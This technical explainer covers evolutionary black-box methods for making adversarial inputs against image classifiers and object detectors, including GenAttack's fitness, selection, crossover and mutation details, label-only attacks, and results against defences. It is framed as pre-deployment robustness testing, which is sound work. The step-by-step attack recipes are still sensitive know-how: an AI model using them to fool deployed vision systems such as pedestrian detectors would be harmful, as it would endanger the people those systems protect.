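# Evolutionary black-box search for adversarial inputs to classifiers and object detectors, and what must be specified for a new task

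## Adversarial inputs, black-box access and evolutionary search

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer even though the correct answer has not changed. In the standard illustration, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, then mislabels it after a program changes some of the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Testers make such inputs before a model goes into service because ordinary test images may never trigger the same errors. Evolutionary search can make them using only the model's outputs, so a tester does not need access to the model's internals.

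The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who also found that random noise is a poor way to look for these errors. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. The digits became hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Changes computed for a particular network, with an average size of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero. Very small changes can therefore cause errors, but random sampling will seldom find them.

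*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. Let x be the original image and y its correct label. An altered image x′ is adversarial if the model's highest-scoring label for x′ is not y, every pixel value stays in its valid range, and the size of the change, ‖x′ − x‖, is at most a limit ε. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if it must produce one particular wrong label.

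The formula does not check that y is still the correct answer. With a large enough ε, a program could remove the cat from a cat photograph, and the result would count as a success. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) acknowledge in a footnote to *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that an input can meet the adversarial criterion even when the model's answer makes perfect sense to a person. The tester therefore has to choose ε as a stand-in for human judgement about whether y is still correct.

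### What classifiers and detectors return

A classifier returns one score for each label in a fixed list, and its answer is the label with the highest score. With three labels, the scores might be cat 0.70, dog 0.20 and fox 0.10, and the answer would be cat. Every image gets the same number of scores, so a tester can compare two outputs entry by entry.

An object detector locates and labels objects in an image. It outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1 (*Object criticality for safer navigation*, 2024). The length of the list depends on the image. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a current detector that produces at most 300 detections per image, each with six numbers: four for the box, one for the confidence and one for the label.

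The detector does not report most of these candidate boxes, because their scores fall below its confidence threshold. Suppose it finds three candidates, with confidences of 0.91, 0.55 and 0.32, and the threshold is 0.5. It reports two objects. If an alteration to the image lowers the middle score from 0.55 to 0.49, the detector reports only one object, although the score has barely changed. With a threshold of 0.3, it would report all three objects before and after the alteration.

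Testers should also find out which number the software compares with the threshold. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) define confidence as the probability that the box holds any object multiplied by the probability of the label, but they filter boxes on the first probability alone. A box with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 therefore passes a threshold of 0.5, but it would fail if the filter used the product, 0.42.

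Testers judge whether a predicted box is in the right place by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If it is 50 pixels too far, they share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so the IoU drops to 0.33. A common cut-off is 0.5, which only the first prediction passes.

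*Beyond Few-shot Object Detection* (2024) counts a detection as correct only if its confidence exceeds the confidence threshold, its label matches and its IoU with the true box exceeds the cut-off. A detector can therefore make more kinds of error than a classifier. It can miss an object, mislabel it, put the box in the wrong place or report an object that is not there. One misplaced box can count as two errors, a false detection and a missed object.

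### Measuring the size of a change

Three measures, or norms, are common. Suppose an image has five pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 255, and an attack adds 3 to one and subtracts 4 from another.

- The L0 norm is the number of changed values, here 2.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, here √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 4.

If the attack instead adds 2 to all five values, the L0 norm rises to 5, while the L2 norm falls to about 4.5 and the L-infinity norm to 2. Which change is smaller therefore depends on the norm. A limit on L0 alone allows large changes to a few pixels, while a limit on L-infinity alone allows small changes to every pixel.

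Papers also report norms using different scales and definitions, which have to be checked before two attacks can be compared. An L-infinity limit of 0.05 on pixel values from 0 to 1 equals about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) divide their norms by the size of the image, so an L0 of 0.072 means that about 7% of the values changed. They also call the squared Euclidean distance L2.

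### What the tester can see

A tester with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute gradients, while a tester with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. Each evaluation of the model on one input is called a query, and an attack's efficiency is usually measured by the number of queries it uses.

A query to a black-box model may return the model's scores (score-based access) or only its answer (label-only access, which many papers call decision-based). Scores make the search much easier because an attacker can use them to tell that an alteration has brought the model closer to an error before any error occurs. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured the difference in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. They ran targeted attacks on an image classifier with 1,000 labels, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and a method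 suited to each kind of access.

| What a query returned | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

One commercial service at the time charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries. At that price, the first attack would have cost about $28 per image and the last about $6,500. These query counts are now out of date. In 2022, Lapid and colleagues needed a median of 276 queries against the same network design under a tighter limit, though on the easier, untargeted task. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only ones.

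For a detector, label-only access means seeing the boxes and their labels but not the confidences. Navaratnarajah and colleagues built attacks that need only this output, and found that also having the confidences allowed smaller and less visible changes.

### Why a gradient helps, and how to do without one

The gradient of a model's error with respect to an image gives the direction to move each pixel value to increase the error, and how strongly the error would respond. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why small changes in these directions can have a large effect. In a model that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, moving every value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. With 100,000 values, weights of size 0.01 and a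 change of 0.004 (about one step on the 0 to 255 scale), the shift is 4. If the directions were random, the effects would mostly cancel out and the shift would typically be only about 0.013. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues found them close enough to linear for the same method to work. A single step along the sign of the gradient, with ε = 0.1, gave one network an error rate of 87% on a standard set of small colour photographs.

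A tester with black-box access cannot compute this gradient, and has three ways around the problem.

The oldest black-box approach is to attack a substitute model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker queries the target with synthetic inputs, trains a second model on the target's outputs, and uses the second model's gradients to make adversarial examples. The method relies on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. How well this works depends heavily on the pair of models. In the 2013 experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, examples made for one digit classifier caused errors in another at rates from 2% to 87%. Transfer remains an active research topic, partly because ready-made examples need no interaction with the target, as *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) points out. In a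 pre-deployment test, however, the tester learns little about the target if the examples fail to transfer.

The second way is to estimate the gradient from queries. The attacker queries the model with one pixel value raised slightly, then with the same value lowered slightly, and uses the difference between the two scores to approximate the gradient for that value. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated that a network whose input is 299 by 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 input values, so a single full estimate takes 536,406 queries, or about three hours at 20 milliseconds each. They avoided making that many queries for each step by updating only a few values at a time. Ilyas and colleagues reduced the number of queries further by changing all the values at once in random patterns and averaging the results.

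Direct search proposes altered inputs, queries the model on each, keeps the promising ones and alters them again. It uses no gradients, not even estimated ones, which gives it an advantage against defences that hide or distort them. However, according to *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), unmodified general-purpose search heuristics needed too many queries to compete with gradient estimation, while several attacks designed for the task did significantly better than gradient estimation.

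### The parts of an evolutionary search

Evolutionary search is a form of direct search that works on many candidates at once. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys its uses and describes the common pattern. The search maintains a population, which here is a set of altered copies of an image. A fitness function scores each candidate based on the model's output for it, and the search ranks the candidates by score. Selection picks parents, preferring higher-ranked candidates. Crossover combines the values of two parents into a child, for instance by taking some pixels from each, and mutation then changes some of the child's values at random. The children form a new population, often together with the best of the older candidates, and the cycle repeats until a candidate causes a failure or the queries run out.

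Papers differ on whether higher or lower fitness is better, which is a matter of convention. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) looks for high values, while Lapid and colleagues look for low ones. Ilyas and colleagues used a method called "natural evolutionary strategies" to estimate a gradient, so despite its name it belongs with the second approach above.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in December 2013, and a year later Goodfellow and colleagues gave the linear explanation and the one-step attack. Both groups relied on white-box access. Evolutionary attacks on classifiers appeared from about 2017, including one that changed a single pixel, and attacks on object detectors followed from about 2020. Since then, according to Dong and colleagues, work on classifiers has moved towards using fewer queries and weaker feedback, while evolutionary search has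 spread to text, speech, malware and the prompts of language models. The underlying weakness remains, and is the subject of a recent theoretical paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### What the tester must decide

The evolutionary loop is much the same from one task to the next, but each task requires its own set of decisions that no algorithm can make. One such task is searching for inputs that fool a detector that has to find pedestrians in images from a car's camera.

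The tester first chooses the search region, meaning the pixels, features or parameters that the search may change. It could be the whole image, only the pixels around the pedestrian, or a few settings such as brightness and blur. The tester then sets the perturbation range, the largest change allowed within that region. If the range is too wide, the search produces images in which a person could not find the pedestrian either, so the detector's failure on them is not evidence of a flaw.

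Then the tester has to define failure. For classifiers, Brendel and colleagues list several options: any wrong label, a chosen wrong label, the true label dropping out of the top few predictions, or a confidence crossing some threshold. For the pedestrian detector, the tester must say whether a missing box, a wrong label and a badly placed box all count, and which confidence and IoU thresholds apply.

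A tester who wants many failures also needs a numerical measure of how different two of them are, because the search can't favour variety without one. A hundred images in which the detector misses the same pedestrian may amount to one finding, but if it misses the pedestrian in one image and detects a second one that isn't there in another, those are probably two findings.

The last thing to specify is the query budget. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines a successful attack as one that finds an adversarial example within both the perturbation limit and a fixed number of queries. A population of 16 over 100 generations uses about 1,600 queries per image. If such a run finds nothing, it shows only that this search, with these settings, found no failure in about 1,600 queries.

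## How selection turns model scores into adversarial inputs

GenAttack (Alzantot et al., 2018) is a genetic algorithm for targeted attacks with score-based access. Newer attacks need fewer queries, but GenAttack has every part of the evolutionary loop in a simple form, and its code is public. It works as follows, where t is the target label, δ is the L-infinity limit and N is the population size.

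1. Make N copies of the original image and add a random number between −δ and δ to every pixel value.
2. Query the model on each copy and compute its fitness. High is better.
3. Stop if the best copy's top label is t, or if the queries have run out.
4. Carry the best copy, called the elite, into the next population unchanged.
5. For each of the other N − 1 places, draw two parents at random, giving fitter copies a higher chance.
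6. Build a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other (crossover).
7. With probability ρ for each pixel value, add a random number between −αδ and αδ (mutation).
8. Clip every value that has moved more than δ from the original back to the limit, then return to step 2.

### From probabilities to fitness

Let p_t be the probability that the model gives to the target label. The fitness of an altered image x is

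F(x) = log p_t − log(sum of the probabilities of all other labels).

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to cat, 0.20 to dog and 0.10 to fox, and the target is fox. The fitness is log(0.10/0.90), or about −2.2 with natural logarithms. If an alteration raises the probability of fox to 0.20, the fitness rises to about −1.4. It reaches zero when the probability of fox is 0.50.

Alzantot and colleagues chose this ratio over p_t alone because they wanted the search to lower the other labels' probabilities as well, and they found it more efficient. However, a standard classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so those of the other labels always sum to 1 − p_t, and the ratio ranks candidates in the same order as p_t. The logarithm changes the spacing between candidates' scores, which matters because the selection step uses the size of the gaps.

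The effect is largest at the start of a targeted attack, when p_t is tiny. Two candidates with p_t of 0.0001 and 0.001 differ by 2.3 in log-ratio fitness. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019), a separate implementation of GenAttack, defines fitness as p_t minus the sum of the other probabilities, without logarithms, so the same candidates differ by only 0.0018. With that code's default selection setting, the better candidate is 0.6% more likely to become a parent. With the log ratio and the same setting, it would be about 2,000 times as likely. A search without the logarithm can therefore proceed almost at random until the target label gains a noticeable share of the probability.

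The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Alzantot and colleagues add 10⁻³⁰ to each probability in their code. This prevents a crash but can't restore information lost to rounding. If a service rounds its scores to three decimal places, all candidates with p_t below 0.0005 receive the same score of zero.

The stopping rule also needs care, because the fittest candidate isn't always one that fools the model. Suppose the model scores candidate A at 0.40 for the target label and 0.45 for another label, and scores candidate B at 0.35 for the target and no more than 0.30 for any other label. A has the higher fitness, but only B is classified as the target. The published algorithm checks only the elite, which is the fittest candidate, so it would miss B. The released code checks the whole population, which requires no extra queries because every candidate has already been scored.

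Comparing the target label's probability, p_t, with the highest probability among the other labels avoids the mismatch. The fitness is then log p_t minus the log of that highest probability, which is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. A tester who would accept any wrong label can instead use the log of the highest wrong label's probability minus the log of the correct label's. For the cat above, that gives log(0.20/0.70), or −1.25.

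### Selection pressure and temperature

GenAttack converts fitness into chances of becoming a parent with the softmax function. Candidate i is drawn with probability

P_i = exp(F_i/τ) / (exp(F_1/τ) + … + exp(F_N/τ)),

where τ, the temperature, sets the selection pressure. The table gives the chances for four candidates with fitness −1, −2, −3 and −4.

| Temperature | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
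| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

A lower temperature favours the best candidate more strongly. TextAttack, a library for attacking text models, uses the same mechanism to choose parents.

GenAttack draws the two parents independently, so it can draw the same candidate twice. Crossover then changes nothing, and the child is just a mutated copy of that candidate. With the four candidates above, this happens for 32% of parent pairs at temperature 2, 48% at temperature 1 and 76% at temperature 0.5.

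When selection pressure is too high, the best fitness climbs quickly and then goes flat, while the candidates become nearly identical apart from recent mutations. They all descend from one early leader, so if that leader was heading towards a poor local optimum, the population contains no alternative. When the pressure is too low, the best fitness rises slowly, the average barely rises, and the candidates stay as varied as they were at the start. The search is then close to adding random noise and recording the best result so far.

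Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (2022), in *Diagnostic metrics for characterizing selection schemes*, tested six ways of choosing parents on eight artificial problems. Simple schemes that concentrate on the best candidates performed best where steady improvement was enough. Only fitness sharing, which lowers the scores of candidates that resemble many others, performed well when candidates had to get worse before they could get better, and it performed poorly on the other problems. Softmax selection wasn't among the six, so the results don't show which temperature to use, but they suggest that no single level of selection pressure suits every model and image.

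The effect of the temperature τ depends on the fitness gaps between candidates, because the formula uses only those gaps divided by τ. If the four candidates had fitness −1.0, −1.1, −1.2 and −1.3, the best would have a 29% chance of selection at temperature 1, hardly more than the 25% of a random pick. At temperature 0.1, its chance would again be 64%. The released code uses 0.1 as its command-line default. With gaps of 1, that setting picks the best candidate more than 99.99% of the time, and crossover practically disappears. With gaps of 0.1, the selection pressure is moderate. A tester should log how often the best candidate becomes a parent and adjust the temperature if that share stays near 1 or near 1/N.

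Elitism means carrying the elite over unchanged, so that mutation can't destroy the best image found so far. A 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 values. If each mutates with probability 0.05, the chance that a child has no mutations is less than one in 10¹⁶, so without elitism the best image would almost certainly be lost after one generation. With elitism, the best fitness can never fall, provided that the model always returns the same scores for the same image. GenAttack protects only this one candidate. In the general scheme that Dong and colleagues describe, all the parents compete with the children for places in the next population, which preserves more of what the search has found but also makes it easier for old candidates to remain.

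### The trap in the crossover rule

When GenAttack builds a child, the fitter parent is supposed to supply more of the pixel values. The paper gives the first parent's share as

p = F_1 / (F_1 + F_2).

This works for positive numbers, but the log-ratio fitness is negative until the target label's probability passes 50%. If the parents have fitness −1 and −3, the fitter parent's share is −1/−4 = 0.25, so it supplies only a quarter of the values.

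The error would affect the whole run. Once p_t passes 50%, the target is the top label and the search stops, so every crossover in a normal run happens while fitness is negative, and the printed rule gives the worse parent the larger share whenever the two differ. The search would probably still make progress, since selection and elitism work correctly, so a tester could easily overlook the fault. If the search continues after its first success, the rule can also produce values that aren't probabilities, such as a share of −1 for parents with fitness 0.5 and −1.

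The released code of Alzantot and colleagues does not have this problem. It uses the parents' softmax chances instead of their raw fitness, so the first parent's share is P_1/(P_1 + P_2), which simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(F_1 − F_2)/τ)).

For fitness −1 and −3 at temperature 1, the fitter parent now supplies 88% of the values. Huawei uses the same rule. The rule is safe for a new implementation because it depends only on the difference between the two fitness values, so each parent's share is always between 0 and 1 and the fitter parent always supplies more. If lower fitness is better, the implementation has to reverse the sign of the difference.

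At low temperatures, this rule takes almost every value from the fitter parent. A simpler alternative is to take each value from either parent with equal probability and let selection favour good candidates. With either rule, calling the crossover function with fitness −1 and −3 quickly shows whether the fitter parent's share is at least half.

### Mutation and clipping

Crossover can only rearrange values that are already in the population. Mutation supplies new ones. Suppose the limit δ is 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, and two parents have changed the same four pixel values by these amounts:

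| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | +8 | −3 | +10 | −6 |
| Parent B | −2 | +7 | +9 | −10 |
| Child after crossover | +8 | −3 | +9 | −6 |
| After mutation | +8 | −3 | +13 | −6 |
| After clipping | +8 | −3 | +10 | −6 |

The child took its third value from parent B and the rest from parent A. With α = 0.4, a mutation can add anything from −4 to +4, and here it added 4 to the third value. This raised the change to 13, so clipping reduced it to 10. A second clip keeps the image valid. If the original pixel value was 250, adding 10 would give 260, which is clipped to 255.

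Implementations differ in where they clip. The released GenAttack code lets the stored changes drift past the limit and clips the image just before each query. The model never receives an image outside the limit, but once a stored value has drifted far past it, mutations to that value don't change the image until they bring it back within the limit. Huawei's code clips the starting noise to the limit but afterward only keeps pixel values in their valid range, so successive mutations can add up and push the final image past the limit. With any implementation, the tester should measure the norm of the difference between each reported adversarial example and its original image.

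### Reducing mutation on a plateau

Large mutations help at the start, when almost any direction might be an improvement. Later, a child that inherits thousands of useful values is likely to lose more than it gains if half of them change again. GenAttack therefore reduces both mutation settings when the search stalls. For its attacks on large photographs, the rules are

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ) and α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ᵏ),

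where k is the number of plateaus so far. The algorithm counts a plateau whenever the elite's fitness has not improved for 100 consecutive generations.

At first, half of the values in each child mutate, by up to 40% of the limit. After five plateaus, about 30% mutate, by up to 24% of the limit. The mutation size reaches its minimum after 10 plateaus, and the mutation probability reaches its minimum after 16. Sixteen plateaus take at least 1,600 generations, so a search that improves steadily keeps fairly large mutations for most of its run. Alzantot and colleagues found that this schedule needed fewer queries than any fixed mutation rate they tried.

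The schedule assumes that the search has stalled because its mutations are too disruptive. A search can also stall because selection pressure was too high and the population has converged on a poor solution. Smaller mutations then make escape harder, and the schedule never increases their size again. *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues, 2023) describes how following the objective too early can lead to a poor solution, and how leaving it means accepting worse scores for a while. A tester can tell the two cases apart by measuring how much the candidates differ. If they are nearly identical, restarting from new random noise makes more sense than reducing the mutation size further.

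The released code detects plateaus differently from the paper. It tracks the gap between the target's probability and the top label's, and registers a plateau after 300 generations without improvement if the gap is more than 0.4, or after 100 if it is smaller. This can happen while fitness is rising. If the target's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 while the top label's rises from 0.60 to 0.70, fitness improves but the gap widens. Detecting plateaus from fitness, which selection already uses, is simpler.

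The counters must also reset for each image. Huawei's version doesn't do this, so when the adaptive option is on, a hard image can make the next image's search start with smaller mutations.

### What the experiments found

Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO, a 2017 attack that estimates gradients. They attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and 100 from ImageNet (larger photographs with 1,000 labels), with a random target label for each image. They used a population size of 6 and set the L-infinity limits to match the average distortion of ZOO's successful examples. The medians below cover only successful attacks.

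| Images | GenAttack success | GenAttack median queries | ZOO success | ZOO median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |

The large gap overstates the advantage of evolutionary search. ZOO searches for a small change that succeeds, while GenAttack stops at the first success within the limit. Better gradient estimation also closed most of the gap within months. On the same ImageNet network, Alzantot and colleagues measured a median of 14,737 queries for the method of Ilyas and colleagues, while Ilyas and colleagues reported 11,550 on a larger set of images. The lower figure is only 4% more than GenAttack needed.

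GenAttack's ImageNet result also depended on two additions to the basic loop, a mutation schedule and a coarser grid of noise values. Without them, the median was 97,493 queries, nearly nine times as many as with them. The paper doesn't report the effect of each addition separately. In an example from the code's instructions, getting the model to label an image of a squirrel as a parking meter took 74,171 queries without the additions and 11,696 with them.

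A population of 6 is small for a genetic algorithm. In a test on 20 images, larger populations succeeded in fewer generations, but each additional member adds a query per generation, and the authors judged 6 a reasonable compromise. The searches therefore ran for many generations with few candidates in each. Since the elite's score is already known, each generation needs only five new queries, and 11,081 queries correspond to 2,216 generations. The released code queries the model with the elite again each generation but doesn't count that query, so a paid service would bill for about 13,300 queries. Huawei's version counts every evaluation. A tester comparing query counts from two programs should first check what each one counts.

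The published settings are not enough to repeat the experiments, because the paper doesn't list the temperature and some of its values differ from those in the authors' example commands. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the paper gives a population of 6, a mutation probability of 0.05 and an α of 1.0. The example commands use a population of 4 for both datasets, with a mutation probability of 0.30 and an α of 0.5 for MNIST, and a mutation probability of 0.05 and an α of 0.25 for CIFAR-10.

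Alzantot and colleagues also attacked defended models. One defence, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples made with other networks to the training data. The others transform the image before the model classifies it, by reducing the number of colour levels, applying JPEG compression, or deleting half of the pixels at random and reconstructing them (total variance minimisation).

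| Defence | Images | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training | ImageNet | 95% | 21,966 |
| Fewer colour levels | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 2,796 |
| Fewer colour levels | ImageNet | 95% | 16,301 |
| JPEG compression | CIFAR-10 | 88% | 3,541 |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 89% | 23,822 |
| Total variance minimisation | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 188,416 |

Ensemble adversarial training roughly doubled the queries but hardly reduced the success rate. ZOO succeeded on only 6% of the same images. Against the two simpler transformations on ImageNet, ZOO succeeded on 8% and 0%, which fits the explanation that the transformations disrupt gradient estimates but leave a usable ranking of candidates. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the limit for JPEG compression and total variance minimisation was 0.15, three times the limit for the others.

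### When the model's outputs are random

Total variance minimisation deletes different pixels each time, so the same image gets different scores from one query to the next, which makes selection less reliable. Suppose two candidates have true fitness −2 and −2.5, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. With one query each, the worse candidate appears better 36% of the time. Averaging 32 queries per candidate reduces this to about 2%.

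Alzantot and colleagues used 32 queries per candidate for this reason. The median of 188,416 queries in the table is 5,888 fitness evaluations times 32. Halving the error of the average takes four times as many queries, so a tester should first query the original image perhaps 50 times to see how much its scores vary. If they don't vary, one query per candidate is enough.

When the model's outputs are random, the search should also re-evaluate the elite in every generation, whereas it can reuse a stored score if the outputs are deterministic. The elite may owe its position to a lucky measurement, and if the search never measures it again, it can block better candidates for many generations.

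Success also needs a stricter definition. Alzantot and colleagues required the model to give the target label three times in a row. An image that produces the target half of the time has a one in eight chance of passing that test. If the search repeats the test in every generation, such an image will probably pass eventually. It is safer to query the final image many more times after the search ends and report how often the model gives the target label. In this experiment the defence had also cut the model's accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 40%, so some wrong answers would have occurred without any attack.

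### When the model returns only a label

With label-only access, the tester can't compute any of the fitness functions above. Candidates without the target label are indistinguishable, so softmax gives them all the same chance of being selected. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out that the label typically changes only when an input is close to the decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different labels. Away from the boundary, a query reveals almost nothing about which direction to search in.

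Label-only searches start from an image that the model already mislabels, however different it looks from the original, and then make it more similar to the original while keeping the label wrong. Fitness is then the size of the change from the original, which the tester can compute without the model. The tester queries the model only to check that each candidate is still mislabeled.

An untargeted attack can start from random noise, and a targeted one from a real photograph of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues start from such a photograph, as does *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025). Binary search then moves the starting image close to the boundary. The program queries the midpoint between the original and the starting image, keeps whichever half contains the change of label, and repeats. If the two images are 60 units apart,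 10 queries locate the boundary on the line between them to within 0.06.

In *EvolBA*, Tajima and Ono (2024) built an evolutionary search on this principle. It minimises the L2 distance from the original and adds a penalty of 1,000 to any candidate the model labels correctly. From a point on the boundary, the algorithm samples 117 nearby candidates and queries the model on each. It moves towards those that still fool the model and away from those that don't, then completes the step with a binary search towards the original.

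They compared this with the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, which walks along the boundary at random, and with HopSkipJump, which estimates the boundary's direction from random samples. For 50 images, the table gives the average L2 distance from the original after 2,000 and 30,000 queries.

| Network | EvolBA | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 20.3 → 3.1 | 16.1 → 3.3 | 75.8 → 3.9 |
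| ResNet-50 | 23.9 → 3.5 | 19.2 → 3.1 | 65.5 → 4.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 21.5 → 1.9 | 50.3 → 31.5 | 75.7 → 2.1 |
| ViT | 29.0 → 3.1 | 21.4 → 3.4 | 72.2 → 3.7 |

After 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump had found smaller changes than EvolBA on three of the four networks, but by the end EvolBA's changes were smaller on three. HopSkipJump's poor result on Inception-v3 probably comes from runs that became stuck, since even the random walk did far better there. When Tajima and Ono started EvolBA from a blend of the original image and the fine detail of a fractal pattern instead of random noise, its distance after 2,000 queries on Inception-v3 fell from 21.5 to 12.2, but this advantage had disappeared by 30,000 queries.

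Another approach estimates a score from labels alone. Ilyas and colleagues make many copies of a candidate, add small random noise to each, and count how many the model still gives the target label. If 30 of 50 copies keep it, the score is 0.6, a rough substitute for the missing probability. But each score takes 50 queries and is zero unless the candidate is near the region the model labels as the target. This helps explain why their label-only attack needed over 200 times as many queries as their attack with full scores.

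Ray search gets a graded score by picking a direction from the original image and finding the distance at which the label changes. It then looks for directions in which that distance is shorter. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) places ray search alongside methods that estimate the direction of the boundary, which typically need many queries for each estimate. An evolutionary search could use the same distance as its fitness, with lower values being better, and would take perhaps 10 queries per candidate.

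Label-only evolutionary search is still improving. *MLA-CoE* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) attacks classifiers that can give an image several labels at once, aiming to remove one label while keeping all the others. The attack starts by blurring the object with that label, which a separate detector locates, and then undoes as much of the change as possible. A candidate's fitness is its L2 norm if the model returns exactly the desired labels, and infinity otherwise, so a candidate that misses the goal can never replace one that meets it. The search then evolves masks that specify which of the remaining changes to keep, working on one group of pixel values at a time.

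With 10,000 queries per image, the method succeeded on 66% to 91% of images, depending on the model and dataset. An earlier evolutionary attack succeeded on 30% to 51%, and a version of the Boundary Attack on 14% to 35%. To count as a success, the L2 norm of the change had to be below 38.8, equivalent to changing every value by 5% of its range. This limit is essential because enough blurring removes the object from the picture, and dropping its label would then be correct.

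## Choosing which part of the input may change

In its basic form, GenAttack may change every value in the image. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and each query returns a single fitness score for all of them. When thousands of values mutate at once, some changes help and others do harm, but selection depends only on their combined effect. A query therefore reveals less about each value when the search may change more of them.

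A tester can make the search smaller by limiting it to one region of the input, but it will then miss failures that require changes outside that region. The table compares several regions for an image of this size.

| Search region | Numbers to set | What the search can't produce |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value | 268,203 | No exclusions |
| A 96 by 96 grid of noise, enlarged to fit the image | 27,648 | Fine detail |
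| One box of 60 by 80 pixels | 14,400 | Changes to the background |
| A 40 by 40 pixel patch with an evolving position | 4,802 | Changes spread over the image |
| 100 transparent circles | 700 | Arbitrary pixel patterns |
| Five pixels with evolving positions | 25 | Changes to larger areas |

How much it helps to limit which values may change depends on the task. A traffic-sign classifier often receives a small crop that the sign almost fills. At 32 by 32 pixels, the crop has 3,072 values, and nearly all of them can affect the classification, so the tester gains little by excluding some. A street scene of 1,280 by 720 pixels has 2,764,800 values, but a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall covers only 12,000. If the search mutates 5% of all values, it changes 138,240 in each child, but only 600 of those are on or right next to the pedestrian. Most of the others have little effect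 on that detection, but all of them add to the size of the change.

### Noise on a coarse grid

For large photographs, Alzantot and colleagues evolved the noise on a coarser grid. Before each query, the program enlarges the noise to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid values. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so if every grid value is within the L-infinity limit, the enlarged noise is too.

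With a 96 by 96 grid, each grid value changes a block of about three by three pixels in roughly the same direction. This probably helps because the first layers of an image network combine neighbouring pixels. For example, if the noise adds or subtracts 3 at random from each of nine pixels, the output of a filter that averages them typically changes by only 1, but if all nine change in the same direction, it changes by 3.

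The grid prevents the search from finding patterns in which neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, and some models may be sensitive to those patterns. It can also make the total change larger. GenAttack's L2 distance was about 20% greater than that of the gradient-estimating attack by Ilyas and colleagues, and Alzantot and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the grid.

A simpler version gives every pixel in a square tile the same change. Tiles of k by k pixels divide the number of values to search by k² (Dai, 2026, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images*), so 4 by 4 tiles leave one sixteenth of them.

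Chen and colleagues note that a small search space may not contain a successful attack, while a large one takes a long time to search. They therefore start with a 32 by 32 grid (3,072 values) and move to finer grids, such as 64 by 64 (12,288 values), as the attack proceeds. An evolutionary search can do the same, and keep most of its progress, by resizing every candidate's noise to the next grid size.

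### A few pixels with evolving positions

The search can also choose the pixels itself. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) let it change a single pixel by any amount. Each candidate is five numbers: two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. They used differential evolution, which makes a child by adding a fraction of the difference between two candidates to a third, and keeps the child only if it scores better than the parent it would replace. The search used a population of 400 candidates and ran for up to 100 generations.

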